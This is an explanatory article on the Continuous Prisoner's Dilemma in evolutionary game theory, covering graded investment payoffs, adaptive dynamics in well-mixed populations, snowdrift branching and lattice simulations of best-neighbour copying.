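# The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma: how graded investment evolves, and how it differs from the two-strategy game

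## From two strategies to any level of investment

In the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide how much to invest in helping the other. An investment lowers the investor's own payoff and raises only the partner's. It can take any value from zero upward, whereas a player in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma either cooperates or defects. Evolutionary biologists use the game to study how cooperation could grow by small steps in a population that starts with almost none. Natural selection drives investment down to zero when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If players instead meet only their neighbours and copy the successful ones, investment can climb from nearly nothing and settle at an intermediate level.

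### The two-strategy game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name. Each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. A defector whose partner cooperates receives the temptation, T, and the partner receives the sucker's payoff, S. Two cooperators each receive the reward, R, and two defectors each receive the punishment, P.

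The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Because T > R and P > S, a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does. Because R > P, two defectors do worse than two cooperators. The standard values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. When players meet repeatedly, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that a pair cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

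Biologists often work with a simpler form, the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c, and its partner receives a benefit b, with b > c > 0. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, a review of the field, set out the payoffs this way:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
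| Payoff to a cooperator | R = b − c | S = −c |
| Payoff to a defector | T = b | P = 0 |

Evolutionary game theory predicts defection without assuming that players reason. Payoffs stand for reproductive success, or for how readily others copy a player, and a strategy that earns more than the average becomes more common. If every pair is equally likely to meet, cooperators always earn less than defectors, and their share shrinks until only defectors remain. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025) argues that this prediction can fail when cooperators have a growth advantage from outside the game, but notes that it has been the field's baseline for decades. Doebeli and Hauert explain that the baseline is useful because cooperation cannot survive in the basic game, so any addition to the model that lets it survive counts as a mechanism promoting cooperation.

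### Why two options seemed too few

Animals can help each other to varying degrees. A vampire bat that has fed can regurgitate a little or a lot of blood for a hungry companion, and an impala can groom its partner briefly or at length. In *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli (2004) cite field studies of both behaviours as the kind of situation they have in mind, and remark that real cooperation is almost never all or nothing.

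Their other complaint is that earlier models could show whether fully formed cooperation would spread or persist, but not how it began. In the two-strategy game, the first cooperator in a population of defectors has to perform the entire cooperative act at once. Ifti and colleagues think it more plausible that cooperation evolved gradually from a selfish state. Hoeksema and Bruna (2000), reviewing theory on mutualism (cooperation between species), similarly objected that an all-or-nothing model cannot represent a relationship that shifts gradually from parasitism to mutualism, or back again when conditions change.

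Graded choice also allows subtler cheating. In *The Trader's Dilemma*, Verhoeff (1992) imagined two traders who exchange closed boxes, one of rice and one of beans. In the two-strategy game, a box is either full or empty. Verhoeff let a trader leave out a few beans and hope the other would not notice. The wronged trader can respond in proportion by sending a box that is a little short, whereas a player with two strategies can vary only how often or how long it retaliates.

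Verhoeff observed that continuous versions were less well known than the original and that a survey of the game's extensions had left them out. There were a few precedents. In 1980 the mathematician Stephen Smale recast the repeated game as a dynamical system in which players respond to running averages of past payoffs, and in 1996 Marcus Frean studied how degrees of cooperation evolve. Interest then grew quickly. Hoeksema and Bruna counted at least six papers from 1997 to 1999 with continuously variable payoffs.

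The game took its present form during that burst of work. In 1998 Michael Doebeli and Nancy Knowlton modelled symbiosis between two species whose members played repeated rounds and could vary how much they gave. They found that very low levels of cooperation could evolve into high ones if both populations had a spatial structure. A year later Timothy Killingback, with Doebeli and Knowlton, simplified this to a single exchange of investments between members of one species and called it the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma. On a grid of players, the average investment rose from almost nothing to a substantial level.

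### Investments, benefits and costs

An investment I gives the partner a benefit B(I) and costs the investor C(I). When the investment is an evolving trait, the usual letters are x for a player's own level and y for the partner's. A player who invests x against a partner who invests y receives

payoff = B(y) − C(x),

and the partner receives B(x) − C(y). Doebeli and Hauert list the usual conditions on the two functions. Both rise with investment. Investing nothing costs nothing and gives nothing, so B(0) = C(0) = 0. And B(I) exceeds C(I) at least for small investments, since otherwise mutual help would leave both players worse off.

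A player's own investment appears in this formula only as a cost. Whatever the partner does, the player earns more by investing less, and earns the most by investing nothing. Investment therefore always evolves to zero unless some mechanism supports it, as Doebeli and Hauert note.

The formula also distinguishes the game from a close relative, the continuous snowdrift game, in which both players benefit from their combined investment and the payoff is B(x + y) − C(x). EvoLudo's online tutorial *The origin of cooperators and defectors* describes how, when players benefit from their own investment in this way, a population can split into high and low investors who coexist even when encounters are random. In the prisoner's dilemma, investors get none of the benefit of their own investment, so random encounters do not reward investing.

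The simplest benefit and cost functions are straight lines, B(I) = bI and C(I) = cI with b > c. Each additional unit of investment adds the same benefit and the same cost, so a pair always gains by raising its investments together, and the modeller has to impose a ceiling. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) still uses these functions, with a ceiling of 1.

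With curved benefit or cost functions, investment doesn't need a ceiling. A benefit saturates if it rises steeply at first and then levels off. For a starving bat, the first mouthful of blood may mean survival, while the tenth adds little. The cost can also curve. If it is quadratic, C(I) = cI², doubling the investment quadruples the cost. The first portion then adds almost no cost, as if the animal gave from a surplus, and later portions cut into what it needs. With a linear benefit bI and this quadratic cost, two players who invest equally do best when each invests I = b/(2c), and the cost equals the benefit at twice that level.

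The example that recurs in the literature pairs a saturating benefit with a straight-line cost. It comes from the 1999 lattice study, and Ifti and colleagues kept it for their own simulations:

B(I) = 8(1 − e^(−I)) and C(I) = 0.7I.

The benefit approaches but never reaches 8, while the cost grows by 0.7 for each unit invested. Ifti and colleagues consider functions of this general shape typical of what one might expect in real biology. Their claim is about the shape, so the values 8 and 0.7 are best read as illustrations.

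Two players who both invest I each receive a payoff of 8(1 − e^(−I)) − 0.7I. This payoff rises with I until the marginal benefit, 8e^(−I), falls to the marginal cost, 0.7. The best common investment is therefore ln(8/0.7), or about 2.44. At this efficient level, each player receives a benefit of 7.30 and bears a cost of 1.71, for a net payoff of 5.59. Each player's investment adds B(I) − C(I) to the pair's total, so no unequal pair of investments yields a larger total.

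The common payoff declines as investment rises past 2.44, and near 11.4 the cost overtakes the benefit, so two players who both invest that much are no better off than two who invest nothing. Ifti and colleagues take this crossing point as the maximum investment that makes sense for a player. But a pair investing between 2.44 and 11.4 would gain by cutting back together, so the efficient level of 2.44 is the better standard for judging how much cooperation a simulation produces.

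### When two levels form a dilemma

Ifti and colleagues note that limiting players to two amounts brings back the standard prisoner's dilemma. This holds in the running example when the two amounts are 0 and 1. If one player invests nothing and the other invests 1, the first receives T = B(1) = 5.06 and the second receives S = −0.70. Two players who both invest 1 receive R = 5.06 − 0.70 = 4.36 each, and two who invest nothing receive P = 0.

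For other pairs of levels the claim needs a qualification. Call the lower level L and the higher one H. The four payoffs are

- T = B(H) − C(L)
- R = B(H) − C(H)
- P = B(L) − C(L)
- S = B(L) − C(H)

The differences T − R and P − S both equal C(H) − C(L), the amount a player saves by choosing the lower level. This amount is always positive, so T > R and P > S hold for every pair. The remaining condition, R > P, holds only if two high investors earn more than two low investors. In the running example, the common payoff rises up to the efficient level of 2.44, so any two levels at or below it form a prisoner's dilemma. The common payoff falls beyond 2.44, so R < P for any two levels at or above it. There is no dilemma in that range, because each player gains by investing less and both gain when both do so.

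A pair of levels on either side of 2.44 can go either way, as the last two rows here illustrate:

| Levels | T | R | P | S | Added benefit ÷ added cost | Dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 5.06 | 4.36 | 0 | −0.70 | 7.2 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 6.22 | 5.52 | 4.36 | 3.66 | 2.7 | yes |
| 3 and 4 | 5.75 | 5.05 | 5.50 | 4.80 | 0.4 | no |
| 1 and 5 | 7.25 | 4.45 | 4.36 | 1.56 | 1.03 | yes, barely |
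| 1 and 6 | 7.28 | 3.78 | 4.36 | 0.86 | 0.8 | no |

In every row, T + S equals R + P apart from rounding, because both sums contain the same two benefits and the same two costs. So 2R > T + S whenever R > P, and any pair of levels that forms a dilemma also meets this extra condition for repeated play.

Each pair of levels is a donation game with a constant added. Moving from L to H costs the player c = C(H) − C(L) and gives the partner b = B(H) − B(L), and the pair forms a dilemma exactly when b > c. The ratio b/c is the same for every pair of levels if both functions are straight lines, but it varies if the benefit saturates. In the running example, the smallest steps up from zero give the partner a benefit of about 11.4 times their cost to the player. At an investment of 1, a further small step gives 4.2 times its cost, and at the efficient level the benefit only equals the cost.

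As investment rises from zero, a population therefore faces a series of dilemmas, each harsher than the last. If a mechanism can sustain cooperation only where the benefit is several times the cost, we would expect it to raise investment above zero but stop working somewhere below the efficient level. A two-strategy model with fixed b and c cannot represent this, because its benefit-to-cost ratio is constant.

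### Populations, mutation and copying

A model of how a population changes needs rules for who meets whom and who leaves successors, in addition to the payoffs between two players.

In a large, well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, all players receive practically the same average benefit, and only their costs differ. Suppose nearly everyone invests 1, which biologists call the resident level. A rare mutant that invests 0.9 still receives a benefit of 5.06, but its cost is 0.63 instead of 0.70. It therefore earns 4.43 against the residents' 4.36, and it spreads. Once it has replaced the residents, everyone earns 4.12. A mutant that invests 0.8 can then spread in the same way. Each small reduction in investment raises the payoff of the player who makes it, but lowers everyone's payoff once the whole population has made it.

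Spatial models put the players on a lattice, a grid with one player in each cell. Players often interact only with those in the eight surrounding cells, called the Moore neighbourhood, and a player's score is the sum of its payoffs from those eight games. A lone player who invests 1 among players who invest nothing loses 0.70 in each game and scores −5.6, while each of its neighbours scores 5.06. An isolated investor therefore does badly on a lattice too. Doebeli and Hauert attribute the survival of cooperators in spatial games to clusters, where cooperators mostly receive help from one another.

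After the games, a player under local imitation may adopt a neighbour's investment, depending on how well that neighbour scored. Killingback and colleagues used best-neighbour copying, in which the player always adopts the investment of its highest-scoring neighbour. For the two-strategy game, Doebeli and Hauert favour a probabilistic procedure that compares a player's average payoff with that of one randomly chosen neighbour, then uses a draw weighted by the comparison to determine who occupies the site next. The neighbours a player plays against are its interaction neighbourhood, and those it compares itself with are its learning neighbourhood. Modellers usually use the same neighbours for both.

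Copying can represent either learning or reproduction, and the calculation is the same for both. In Ifti and colleagues' economic interpretation, people imitate more successful partners and sometimes make mistakes. In their biological interpretation, the offspring of a successful individual take over a neighbouring site and sometimes differ from their parent.

The mistakes and differences are mutations, and they are the only source of new levels of investment. In the graded game, mutations are typically small, so an investment of 1 might become 0.95 or 1.08. In the two-strategy game, the only possible mutations turn a defector into a full cooperator or the reverse.

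### When graded choice makes no difference

When the benefit and cost functions are linear, the continuous game has the same expected payoffs as a two-strategy game in which players cooperate at random. If investments run from 0 to 1, with B(x) = bx and C(x) = cx, a player who invests x against a partner who invests y receives by − cx. In the donation game, a player who cooperates with probability x against a partner who cooperates with probability y loses c with probability x and gains b with probability y, so the expected payoff is also by − cx. Investing 0.3 every time therefore has the same expected payoff against any partner as cooperating fully with probability 0.3. Similarly, a large well-mixed population in which everyone invests 0.3 has the same average payoff as one in which 30 per cent cooperate and the rest defect.

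Verhoeff noticed the connection in a more general setting. The Trader's Dilemma fills in the space between the four payoffs of the two-strategy game by linear interpolation:

payoff = xyR + x(1 − y)S + (1 − x)yT + (1 − x)(1 − y)P.

This is the expected payoff of two players who cooperate with probabilities x and y. *Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games* (2026) uses the same formula and points out that it is the only extension that is linear in each player's choice and reproduces the four original payoffs. The paper nonetheless treats x as an intensity, such as the fraction of a resource that a player shares. It acknowledges that nonlinear payoffs would change the quantitative results.

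Verhoeff's game and the investment game are both described as continuous prisoner's dilemmas, but they overlap only partly. Multiplying out the interpolation formula gives an xy term with coefficient R + P − S − T. If R + P = S + T, as in the donation game, the term vanishes and the payoff surface is a plane. With the customary numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0, the coefficient is −1 and the payoff becomes 1 − x + 4y − xy. Full cooperation then lowers a player's payoff by 1 against a defector and by 2 against a cooperator. No choice of B and C can reproduce this, because in B(y) − C(x) the amount a player loses by investing never depends on the partner. Results for one game therefore do not automatically carry over to the other.

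Curved functions break this equivalence, so they are one possible source of any effect of graded choice in the investment game. In the running example, a partner who always invests 0.5 provides a benefit of 3.15. A partner who tosses a coin and invests either 1 or nothing provides 2.53 on average, at the same average cost of 0.35. Steady moderate help is worth more than occasional full help because the benefit saturates.

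Small mutations matter even if the functions are linear, because they let a population reach cooperation gradually. A population with graded investment can pass through levels such as 0.001 and 0.01, where a rare mutant risks very little at each step, whereas a two-strategy population can reach cooperation only through individuals who cooperate fully.

Chance can also make the two games differ. Even when two players have the same expected payoff, the score of one who cooperates at random varies from round to round with the same partners, whereas always investing 0.3 adds no such variation. A rule that selects the highest score in a neighbourhood will therefore sometimes select a player who was only lucky.

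Local copying is the least obvious of these sources. On a lattice with straight-line functions, no mutation and only two levels of investment, 0 and 0.1, every score is one tenth of what it would be with the levels 0 and 1. The ranking of neighbours is therefore unchanged, and best-neighbour copying produces the same sequence of patterns. A difference can appear only when three or more levels are side by side. A modest investor may then have both a generous neighbour and one who gives nothing, which cannot happen on the two-strategy lattice.

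## Mathematical analysis when everyone meets everyone

A mutant that invests 0.9 among residents who invest 1 spreads because it has lower costs and receives the same benefits. Adaptive dynamics, a branch of evolutionary theory for traits that vary continuously, extends this calculation to every level of investment and to any benefit and cost functions. It gives a short proof that investment in the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma always falls in a well-mixed population.

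### From a mutant's advantage to a direction of change

Suppose every resident of a large, well-mixed population invests x, and a mutant appears who invests y. While the mutant is rare, both it and the residents meet almost only residents. The mutant's advantage is therefore its payoff against a resident minus a resident's payoff against another resident. Biologists call this difference the invasion fitness and write it f_x(y). The mutant spreads if f_x(y) is positive and dies out if it is negative.

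The selection gradient, D(x), is the slope of the invasion fitness at y = x, as the mutant's investment varies and the residents' stays fixed. If D(x) is positive, mutants who invest slightly more than the residents spread. If it is negative, those who invest slightly less spread. Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, notes that a mutant very similar to the residents not only invades but replaces them. The population then has a new resident level, and the same calculation applies to the next mutant. If each replacement finishes before another mutant arrives, investment follows the equation

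dx/dt = m D(x).

Here m is a positive number that represents the supply of mutations. In *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, Sasaki and Okada (2015) express it as half the product of the mutation probability, the variance of mutation sizes and the population size. The sign of D(x) gives the direction of change, and m affects only its speed.

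### Investment falls from any starting level

In the dilemma, the mutant receives B(x) from a resident partner and pays C(y). A resident receives the same B(x) and pays C(x). The invasion fitness is therefore

f_x(y) = [B(x) − C(y)] − [B(x) − C(x)] = C(x) − C(y),

and the selection gradient is D(x) = −C′(x). The benefit function has dropped out. Since costs rise with investment, the gradient is negative, and investment declines towards zero wherever it starts.

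In the running example, the gradient is −0.7 at every investment level, so a population that starts at 5 falls past the efficient level of 2.44 without slowing down. Each member's payoff first rises from 4.45 to 5.59, then falls to zero.

The expression C(x) − C(y) is positive for every y below x, so the result doesn't depend on mutations being small. A mutant who invests nothing has the largest advantage. The result also holds in a mixed population, because the players' payoffs still differ only in their costs.

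The shape of the cost function affects how investment approaches zero. With the quadratic cost C(x) = cx², the gradient is −2cx, so the downward pressure at an investment of 0.01 is a hundredth of the pressure at 1. Investment then decays exponentially toward zero without reaching it. A mutant who invests 0.01 among players who invest nothing has a cost of only 0.0001c, and mutation can easily keep such small investments in the population. Near zero, a mechanism that rewards investing even slightly would have almost no downward pressure to overcome. With the straight-line cost of the running example, it would have to overcome the full 0.7 per unit from the start.

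### How fast investment falls

Ispolatov and colleagues derived the speed of the decline as a baseline for their simulations of competing groups. Within each group, everyone meets everyone, and benefits and costs are linear. A player's birth rate increases exponentially with its payoff. When selection is weak, the average investment x̄ changes at the rate

dx̄/dt = −βwcV / [1 + w x̄ (b − c)],

where β is the average birth rate, w is the selection strength and V is the variance of investment within the group.

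The benefit b appears in the denominator but has almost no effect. With the baseline values in the simulations (b = 2.5, c = 1 and w at most 0.001), the denominator is never more than 1.0015. The benefit remains there only because of the approximation. In the exact equations it cancels, because the model divides each player's birth rate by a group average that contains the same benefit. The average investment effectively falls at the rate βwcV, in proportion to the cost and the variance.

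The variance matters because selection can only act on differences in investment that are already present. If everyone invests 0.5, all payoffs are equal and the decline stops, even though anyone who invested less would do better. It resumes once mutation restores some variety. Ispolatov and colleagues represent mutation as a slow diffusion of investments. With β = 1000 and w = 0.001, a group whose investments are spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, and its average falls by about 0.08 per unit of time. The decline slows as the high investors disappear and the remaining players become more alike. Mutation also keeps the final average slightly above zero, because a player who invests nothing can only mutate upwards.

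### The two-strategy game ends in the same place

For the two-strategy game, theorists usually use the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. If a fraction n of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns nb − c on average and a defector earns nb. By Hauert's equations, the share of cooperators therefore changes at the rate

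dn/dt = −c n(1 − n).

The benefit cancels out here too. If we count cooperation as an investment of 1 and defection as 0, the average investment is n and its variance is n(1 − n). So the average falls at a rate proportional to the cost times the variance, as in the graded game.

Average investment falls differently in the two games, however. In the two-strategy game, it falls because there are fewer cooperators, though each one still invests the full amount. In the graded game with small mutations, investment falls across the whole population, with everyone investing nearly the same amount at any moment.

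A population of half cooperators and half defectors has a variance in investment of 0.25. A graded population with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a variance of 0.0025, so its average investment falls a hundred times more slowly. In the time units of the replicator equation, cooperators fall from 90 to 10 per cent of the population in about 4.4/c. A graded population that keeps a standard deviation of 0.05 takes 320/c to fall from an average of 0.9 to 0.1. Graded investment can therefore delay the loss of cooperation considerably, but only while the population contains no very low investors.

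### Levels where evolution can stop, and levels where it splits

In other games, the selection gradient can be zero at some intermediate level, x*, which theorists call a singular strategy. A singular strategy is convergence stable if populations near it evolve towards it, which requires the gradient to be positive just below x* and negative just above. The strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone has adopted it, every nearby mutant does worse than the residents.

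A population can evolve to an investment level x* that mutants can still invade, because a given mutant's advantage changes as the residents change. Invasion fitness is then at a minimum at x*, so mutants that invest slightly more or slightly less than the residents do better than they do. The population splits into high and low investors who coexist, a process called evolutionary branching.

*The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* (Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback, 2004) found branching in the continuous snowdrift game, where the benefit depends on the two players' joint investment. Hauert's example is yeast, whose cells secrete an enzyme that turns sucrose into food for themselves and their neighbours. A cell surrounded by non-producers may do better to make some enzyme than to starve.

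A mutant who invests y among residents who invest x now receives B(x + y) and pays C(y). The invasion fitness and the gradient become

f_x(y) = B(x + y) − C(y) − B(2x) + C(x), and D(x) = B′(2x) − C′(x).

Evolution can stop at an investment level x* where the marginal benefit of a player's own investment equals its marginal cost. This level is convergence stable if 2B″(2x*) < C″(x*) and evolutionarily stable if B″(2x*) < C″(x*). The first condition has a factor of 2 because both partners' investments change when the resident level moves, whereas a mutant changes only its own. (Hauert's chapter misprints the second condition with 2B″, which would make the two conditions identical and branching impossible.) Branching requires 2B″ < C″ < B″, so both functions must flatten as investment rises, and the cost must curve more sharply than the benefit but less than twice as sharply.

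Doebeli and Hauert simulated populations of 10,000 players with quadratic functions and investments between 0 and 1. Their five parameter sets give these gradients and outcomes, with z for the joint investment:

| Benefit B(z) | Cost C(x) | Gradient D(x) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6z − 1.4z² | 4.56x − 1.6x² | 1.44 − 2.4x | evolves to 0.6, then splits |
| 7z − 1.5z² | 4.6x − x² | 2.4 − 4x | evolves to 0.6 and stays |
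| 3.4z − 0.5z² | 4x − 1.5x² | x − 0.6 | moves away from 0.6, to 0 or 1 |
| 7z − 1.5z² | 8x − x² | −1 − 4x | falls to 0 |
| 7z − 1.5z² | 2x − x² | 5 − 4x | rises to 1 |

The first two populations both converge on an investment of 0.6, and their outcomes differ only because the curvature of the invasion fitness differs. In the first, mutants who invest 0.5 or 0.7 earn 0.002 more than the residents and spread, while in the second they earn 0.005 less and disappear. The fourth population behaves as in the prisoner's dilemma, because the benefit a player gets from its own investment is too small to cover the cost.

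After the split in the first population, the two branches move apart until one invests 1 and the other invests nothing. At equilibrium about 59 per cent are full investors, so the average investment is about 0.59, almost the same as before the split, but the average payoff has fallen from 3.02 to 2.69. *Evolution of cooperation and costly incentives in the continuous snowdrift game* (2016) likewise notes that branching into full investors and non-investors raises average cooperation negligibly at best and lowers the average payoff. Doebeli and Hauert call such an unequal outcome the "Tragedy of the Commune". In the tragedy of the commons, by contrast, helping benefits only others and selection eliminates it.

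Sasaki and Okada found that the process can also run in reverse. If the second population in the table can invest only 0 or 1, the replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture with about 63 per cent full investors. If players can also make small changes to their investments, the high and low investors evolve towards each other. One group may die out on the way, but everyone ends up investing near 0.6. The coexistence of cooperators and defectors in the snowdrift game can therefore result from allowing only two levels of investment. In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, allowing more levels does not change the outcome in this way.

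### Why the dilemma cannot split

Two levels of investment can coexist in a well-mixed population only if each spreads when it is rare, so f_x(y) and f_y(x) must both be positive. In the prisoner's dilemma, f_x(y) = C(x) − C(y) and f_y(x) = C(y) − C(x). One is the negative of the other, so they cannot both be positive, and the lower investor always wins.

In the snowdrift game, the two invasion fitnesses add up to 2B(x + y) − B(2x) − B(2y). This sum is positive whenever the benefit levels off, so both fitnesses can be positive. An extra unit of investment is worth more to a player whose partner invests little, so high and low investors each do relatively well when the other type is common.

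The benefit in the running example also levels off, but in the dilemma an extra unit of investment returns nothing to the player who makes it, whoever the partner is. Branching can occur in the dilemma only if what players receive depends on what they give, as can happen among neighbours.

### Rare mutations and large populations

Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, examined the assumption that one type replaces another before the next mutant arrives. They studied the Hawk-Dove game, which has the same strategic structure as the two-strategy snowdrift game, and let players differ in their probability of fighting. If one type fights more often than the equilibrium probability and another less often, the two coexist for a time that grows exponentially with population size, so new mutants will usually arrive long before either type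 dies out.

Chance also has lasting effects there. Suppose the equilibrium probability of fighting is one half and the population starts with equal numbers of pure hawks, pure doves and players who fight half the time. The players who mix die out in about half of all cases, leaving hawks and doves, according to the formula of Nunn and colleagues. A larger population doesn't change those odds. A deterministic model cannot predict this, since it treats a population where everyone fights half the time as equivalent to an even mixture of hawks and doves.

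These results give more reason for caution about the snowdrift game than about the dilemma. In the dilemma, the lower investor does better in every mixture, so two investment levels cannot coexist stably. If several mutants are present at once, investment still declines, though at a different speed.

A finite population makes a different correction necessary, because a disadvantageous mutant can take over by luck. For weak selection in a population of N players, Hauert gives the probability that a single cooperator's descendants replace all defectors as

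1/N − (w/2N)[b + (N − 1)c].

Cooperators are less likely to succeed than a mutant with no effect on payoffs, which would succeed with probability 1/N. The benefit b now lowers their chances, because cooperators help everyone except themselves. Any two investment levels form a donation game with a constant added, so the formula also applies to the graded game if b and c stand for the added benefit and cost of the mutant's step. With a quadratic cost, the cost term becomes negligible for very small steps up from zero but the benefit term remains, so in a finite population selection still pushes investment down somewhat, even near zero.

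In the running example, with 100 players and a selection strength of 0.01, a neutral mutant takes over 1 per cent of the time. Among players who invest nothing, a mutant who invests 0.1 takes over about 0.96 per cent of the time, and one who invests 1 about 0.67 per cent. Small steps upward are almost neutral, so chance can raise investment a little in a small population before selection brings it down again.

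The proof that investment vanishes relies most heavily on random encounters. They give every player practically the same benefit, so the benefit cancels when players' payoffs are compared. The analysis therefore cannot show how the size or shape of the benefit might help cooperation. On a lattice, investors can cluster, and the benefit no longer cancels.

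## Simulations of copying the best neighbour on a lattice

On a lattice, two players who invest different amounts usually have different neighbours, so they receive different benefits. Martin Nowak and Robert May found in 1992 that this can be enough for cooperators to survive in the two-strategy game. Killingback, Doebeli and Knowlton (1999) applied nearly the same rules to graded investment and found that cooperation grew from almost nothing.

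### Cooperators and defectors on a grid

Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, trace the approach to Robert Axelrod, who in 1984 had players on a grid copy their most successful neighbour. Axelrod's players met repeatedly, so a defector could expect retaliation. Nowak and May removed that threat by using players with no memory, who either always cooperated or always defected. In each generation, a player met each of its neighbours once and added up its payoffs. The highest scorer among a cell's owner and its neighbours then took over the cell. All cells updated simultaneously and the rules involved no randomness, so the starting pattern determined everything that followed.

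Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned b from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0, so the only payoff that varied was the temptation b, which was always above 1. This is a borderline case of the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperators and defectors both earn nothing against a defector. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the lattice game behaves qualitatively the same if a cooperator suffers a small loss against a defector.

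In *Spatial Games*, Nowak (2006) works out the thresholds for players with eight neighbours. A cooperator on a straight border with defectors has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5. The defector opposite has three and scores 3b, so cooperators advance along straight borders if b is below 5/3. A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 5b. The cooperators next to it can also copy cooperators further back, who score 8, so the corner expands only if b is above 8/5.

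At temptations between 8/5 and 5/3, clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors grow, collide and break up. The pattern never settles on any practical timescale, but cooperators make up about 30 per cent of the population from most starting patterns. Cooperators hold the majority at lower temptations, while defectors take over most of the lattice at higher temptations, although some static clusters of cooperators can survive. Nowak and May also let each player play against itself, which adds 1 to a cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's. This moves the range to temptations between 1.8 and 2, where Nowak and Sigmund give the cooperators' share as about 32 per cent.

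These results are more about how cooperation survives than how it begins. A lone cooperator scores 0 while its neighbours score b, so it disappears in one step. Cooperators can spread only if several of them are already next to each other.

The thresholds also don't carry over directly to graded investment. The payoffs for any two investment levels satisfy T + S = R + P, but in Nowak and May's game T + S = b and R + P = 1. No pair of investments can reproduce their game, so the conditions along borders and at corners have to be derived again.

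### The 1999 simulation

An unpublished study by Mar and St. Denis had already put graded cooperation on a lattice in 1994, but in a repeated game. Ifti and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 1999 study, describe its procedure, which amounts to this:

1. Place 4,900 players on a 70 × 70 grid whose opposite edges join, so that every player has eight neighbours. Give each an initial investment of at most 0.0001.
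2. Let each player play its eight neighbours, investing the same amount in every game, with the benefit and cost functions of the running example.
3. Add up each player's eight payoffs to obtain its score.
4. Let each player adopt the investment of its highest-scoring neighbour, or keep its own if no neighbour scored higher.
5. With probability 0.01, replace a player's new investment by a random value from a normal distribution centred on it, with a width of about 10 per cent.
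6. Return to step 2, and record the average investment every few generations.

The average investment rose from almost zero to about 1.05 and then fluctuated around that value. Mutation changed the investments of about 49 players in each generation, mostly by small amounts. The 10 per cent most naturally refers to a player's own investment, in which case the rise from 0.0001 to 1.05 is equivalent to 97 successive increases of 10 per cent. Because mutations would then be proportional to investment, a player who invests exactly nothing could never mutate, so the simulation has to start slightly above zero.

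An average investment of 1.05 is about 43 per cent of the efficient level of 2.44. If everyone invested 1.05, each player would receive a benefit of 5.20 per game at a cost of 0.74, for a net payoff of 4.47, or 80 per cent of the 5.59 available at the efficient level. Players get most of the possible gain from less than half of the efficient investment because the first units invested help the partner most. The actual average payoff would be a little lower because investments vary around 1.05, and when benefits saturate, investing above the average adds less benefit than investing the same amount below it removes.

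### A straight edge between high and low investors

Killingback and colleagues attributed the rise to the same clustering that protects cooperators in two-strategy games. According to Doebeli and Hauert, cooperation generally requires positive assortment, meaning that cooperators receive help from other cooperators more often than the population average would predict. We can calculate how much assortment the lattice provides by considering a straight edge between two regions.

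Suppose everyone to the left of a vertical line invests H and everyone to the right invests a smaller amount, L. A high investor at the edge has three neighbours to its left, two in its own column and three across the line, so five of its neighbours invest H and three invest L. For a low investor at the edge the numbers are reversed. Their scores are

- edge H: 5B(H) + 3B(L) − 8C(H)
- edge L: 3B(H) + 5B(L) − 8C(L)

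The high investor receives the larger benefit from two more neighbours, but pays the higher cost in all eight games. No other low investor within reach scores more than the one at the edge. It therefore copies H if

2[B(H) − B(L)] > 8[C(H) − C(L)].

The added benefit must be more than four times the added cost. In a well-mixed population, the two players would have the same mix of partners, so the left side would be zero and the inequality could never hold.

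For two nearby levels, the condition becomes B′(I) > 4C′(I). In the running example this is 8e^(−I) > 2.8, which holds for I below ln(8/2.8), or about 1.05. With levels of 0.9 and 1, the low investor at the edge scores 33.87 and the high investor scores 33.93, so the low investor copies the high one and the edge moves to the right. With levels of 1.1 and 1.2, the low investor scores 0.05 more than the high one and keeps its investment.

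The edge doesn't necessarily move left in that case, because the high investor has better models behind it. In the second column from the edge, a player has eight high neighbours and scores 8B(H) − 8C(H). The edge player gives up its high investment only if the low investor across the line outscores this protected player as well:

3B(H) + 5B(L) − 8C(L) > 8B(H) − 8C(H).

This simplifies to 8[C(H) − C(L)] > 5[B(H) − B(L)], so the high investors retreat only if the ratio of added benefit to added cost is below 1.6. In the running example, for small differences in investment, this happens at investment levels above 1.97. At levels between 1.05 and 1.97, a straight edge does not move.

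The position of the edge therefore depends on a few players near it. Most low investors are far from any high investor and score poorly, but their scores don't affect what happens at the edge. Nowak and Sigmund point out that in noisier versions of the two-strategy game, cooperators can die out even while earning more on average than defectors, because the few defectors who touch cooperators outscore them.

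### Corners, diagonals and lone mutants

Straight edges stop advancing at an investment of 1.05, which closely matches where investment stops in the simulation. This match does not establish that the straight edges are the cause, because other patterns under the same copying rule give other thresholds.

A lone low investor among high investors receives the higher benefit from all eight neighbours and invests less than any of them. It has the highest score in its neighbourhood at any ratio, so all eight neighbours copy it, forming a block of nine. The low investors in the block mostly meet each other. If the ratio is above 8/3, the block cannot grow further. If it is above 4, the block loses its corners and shrinks back to a single player, which then expands again.

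A lone high investor invests more than its neighbours and receives no more than they do, so it copies one of them in the next step. Four high investors in a square survive and multiply only if the ratio is above 8. Nine in a square do so if it is above 4.

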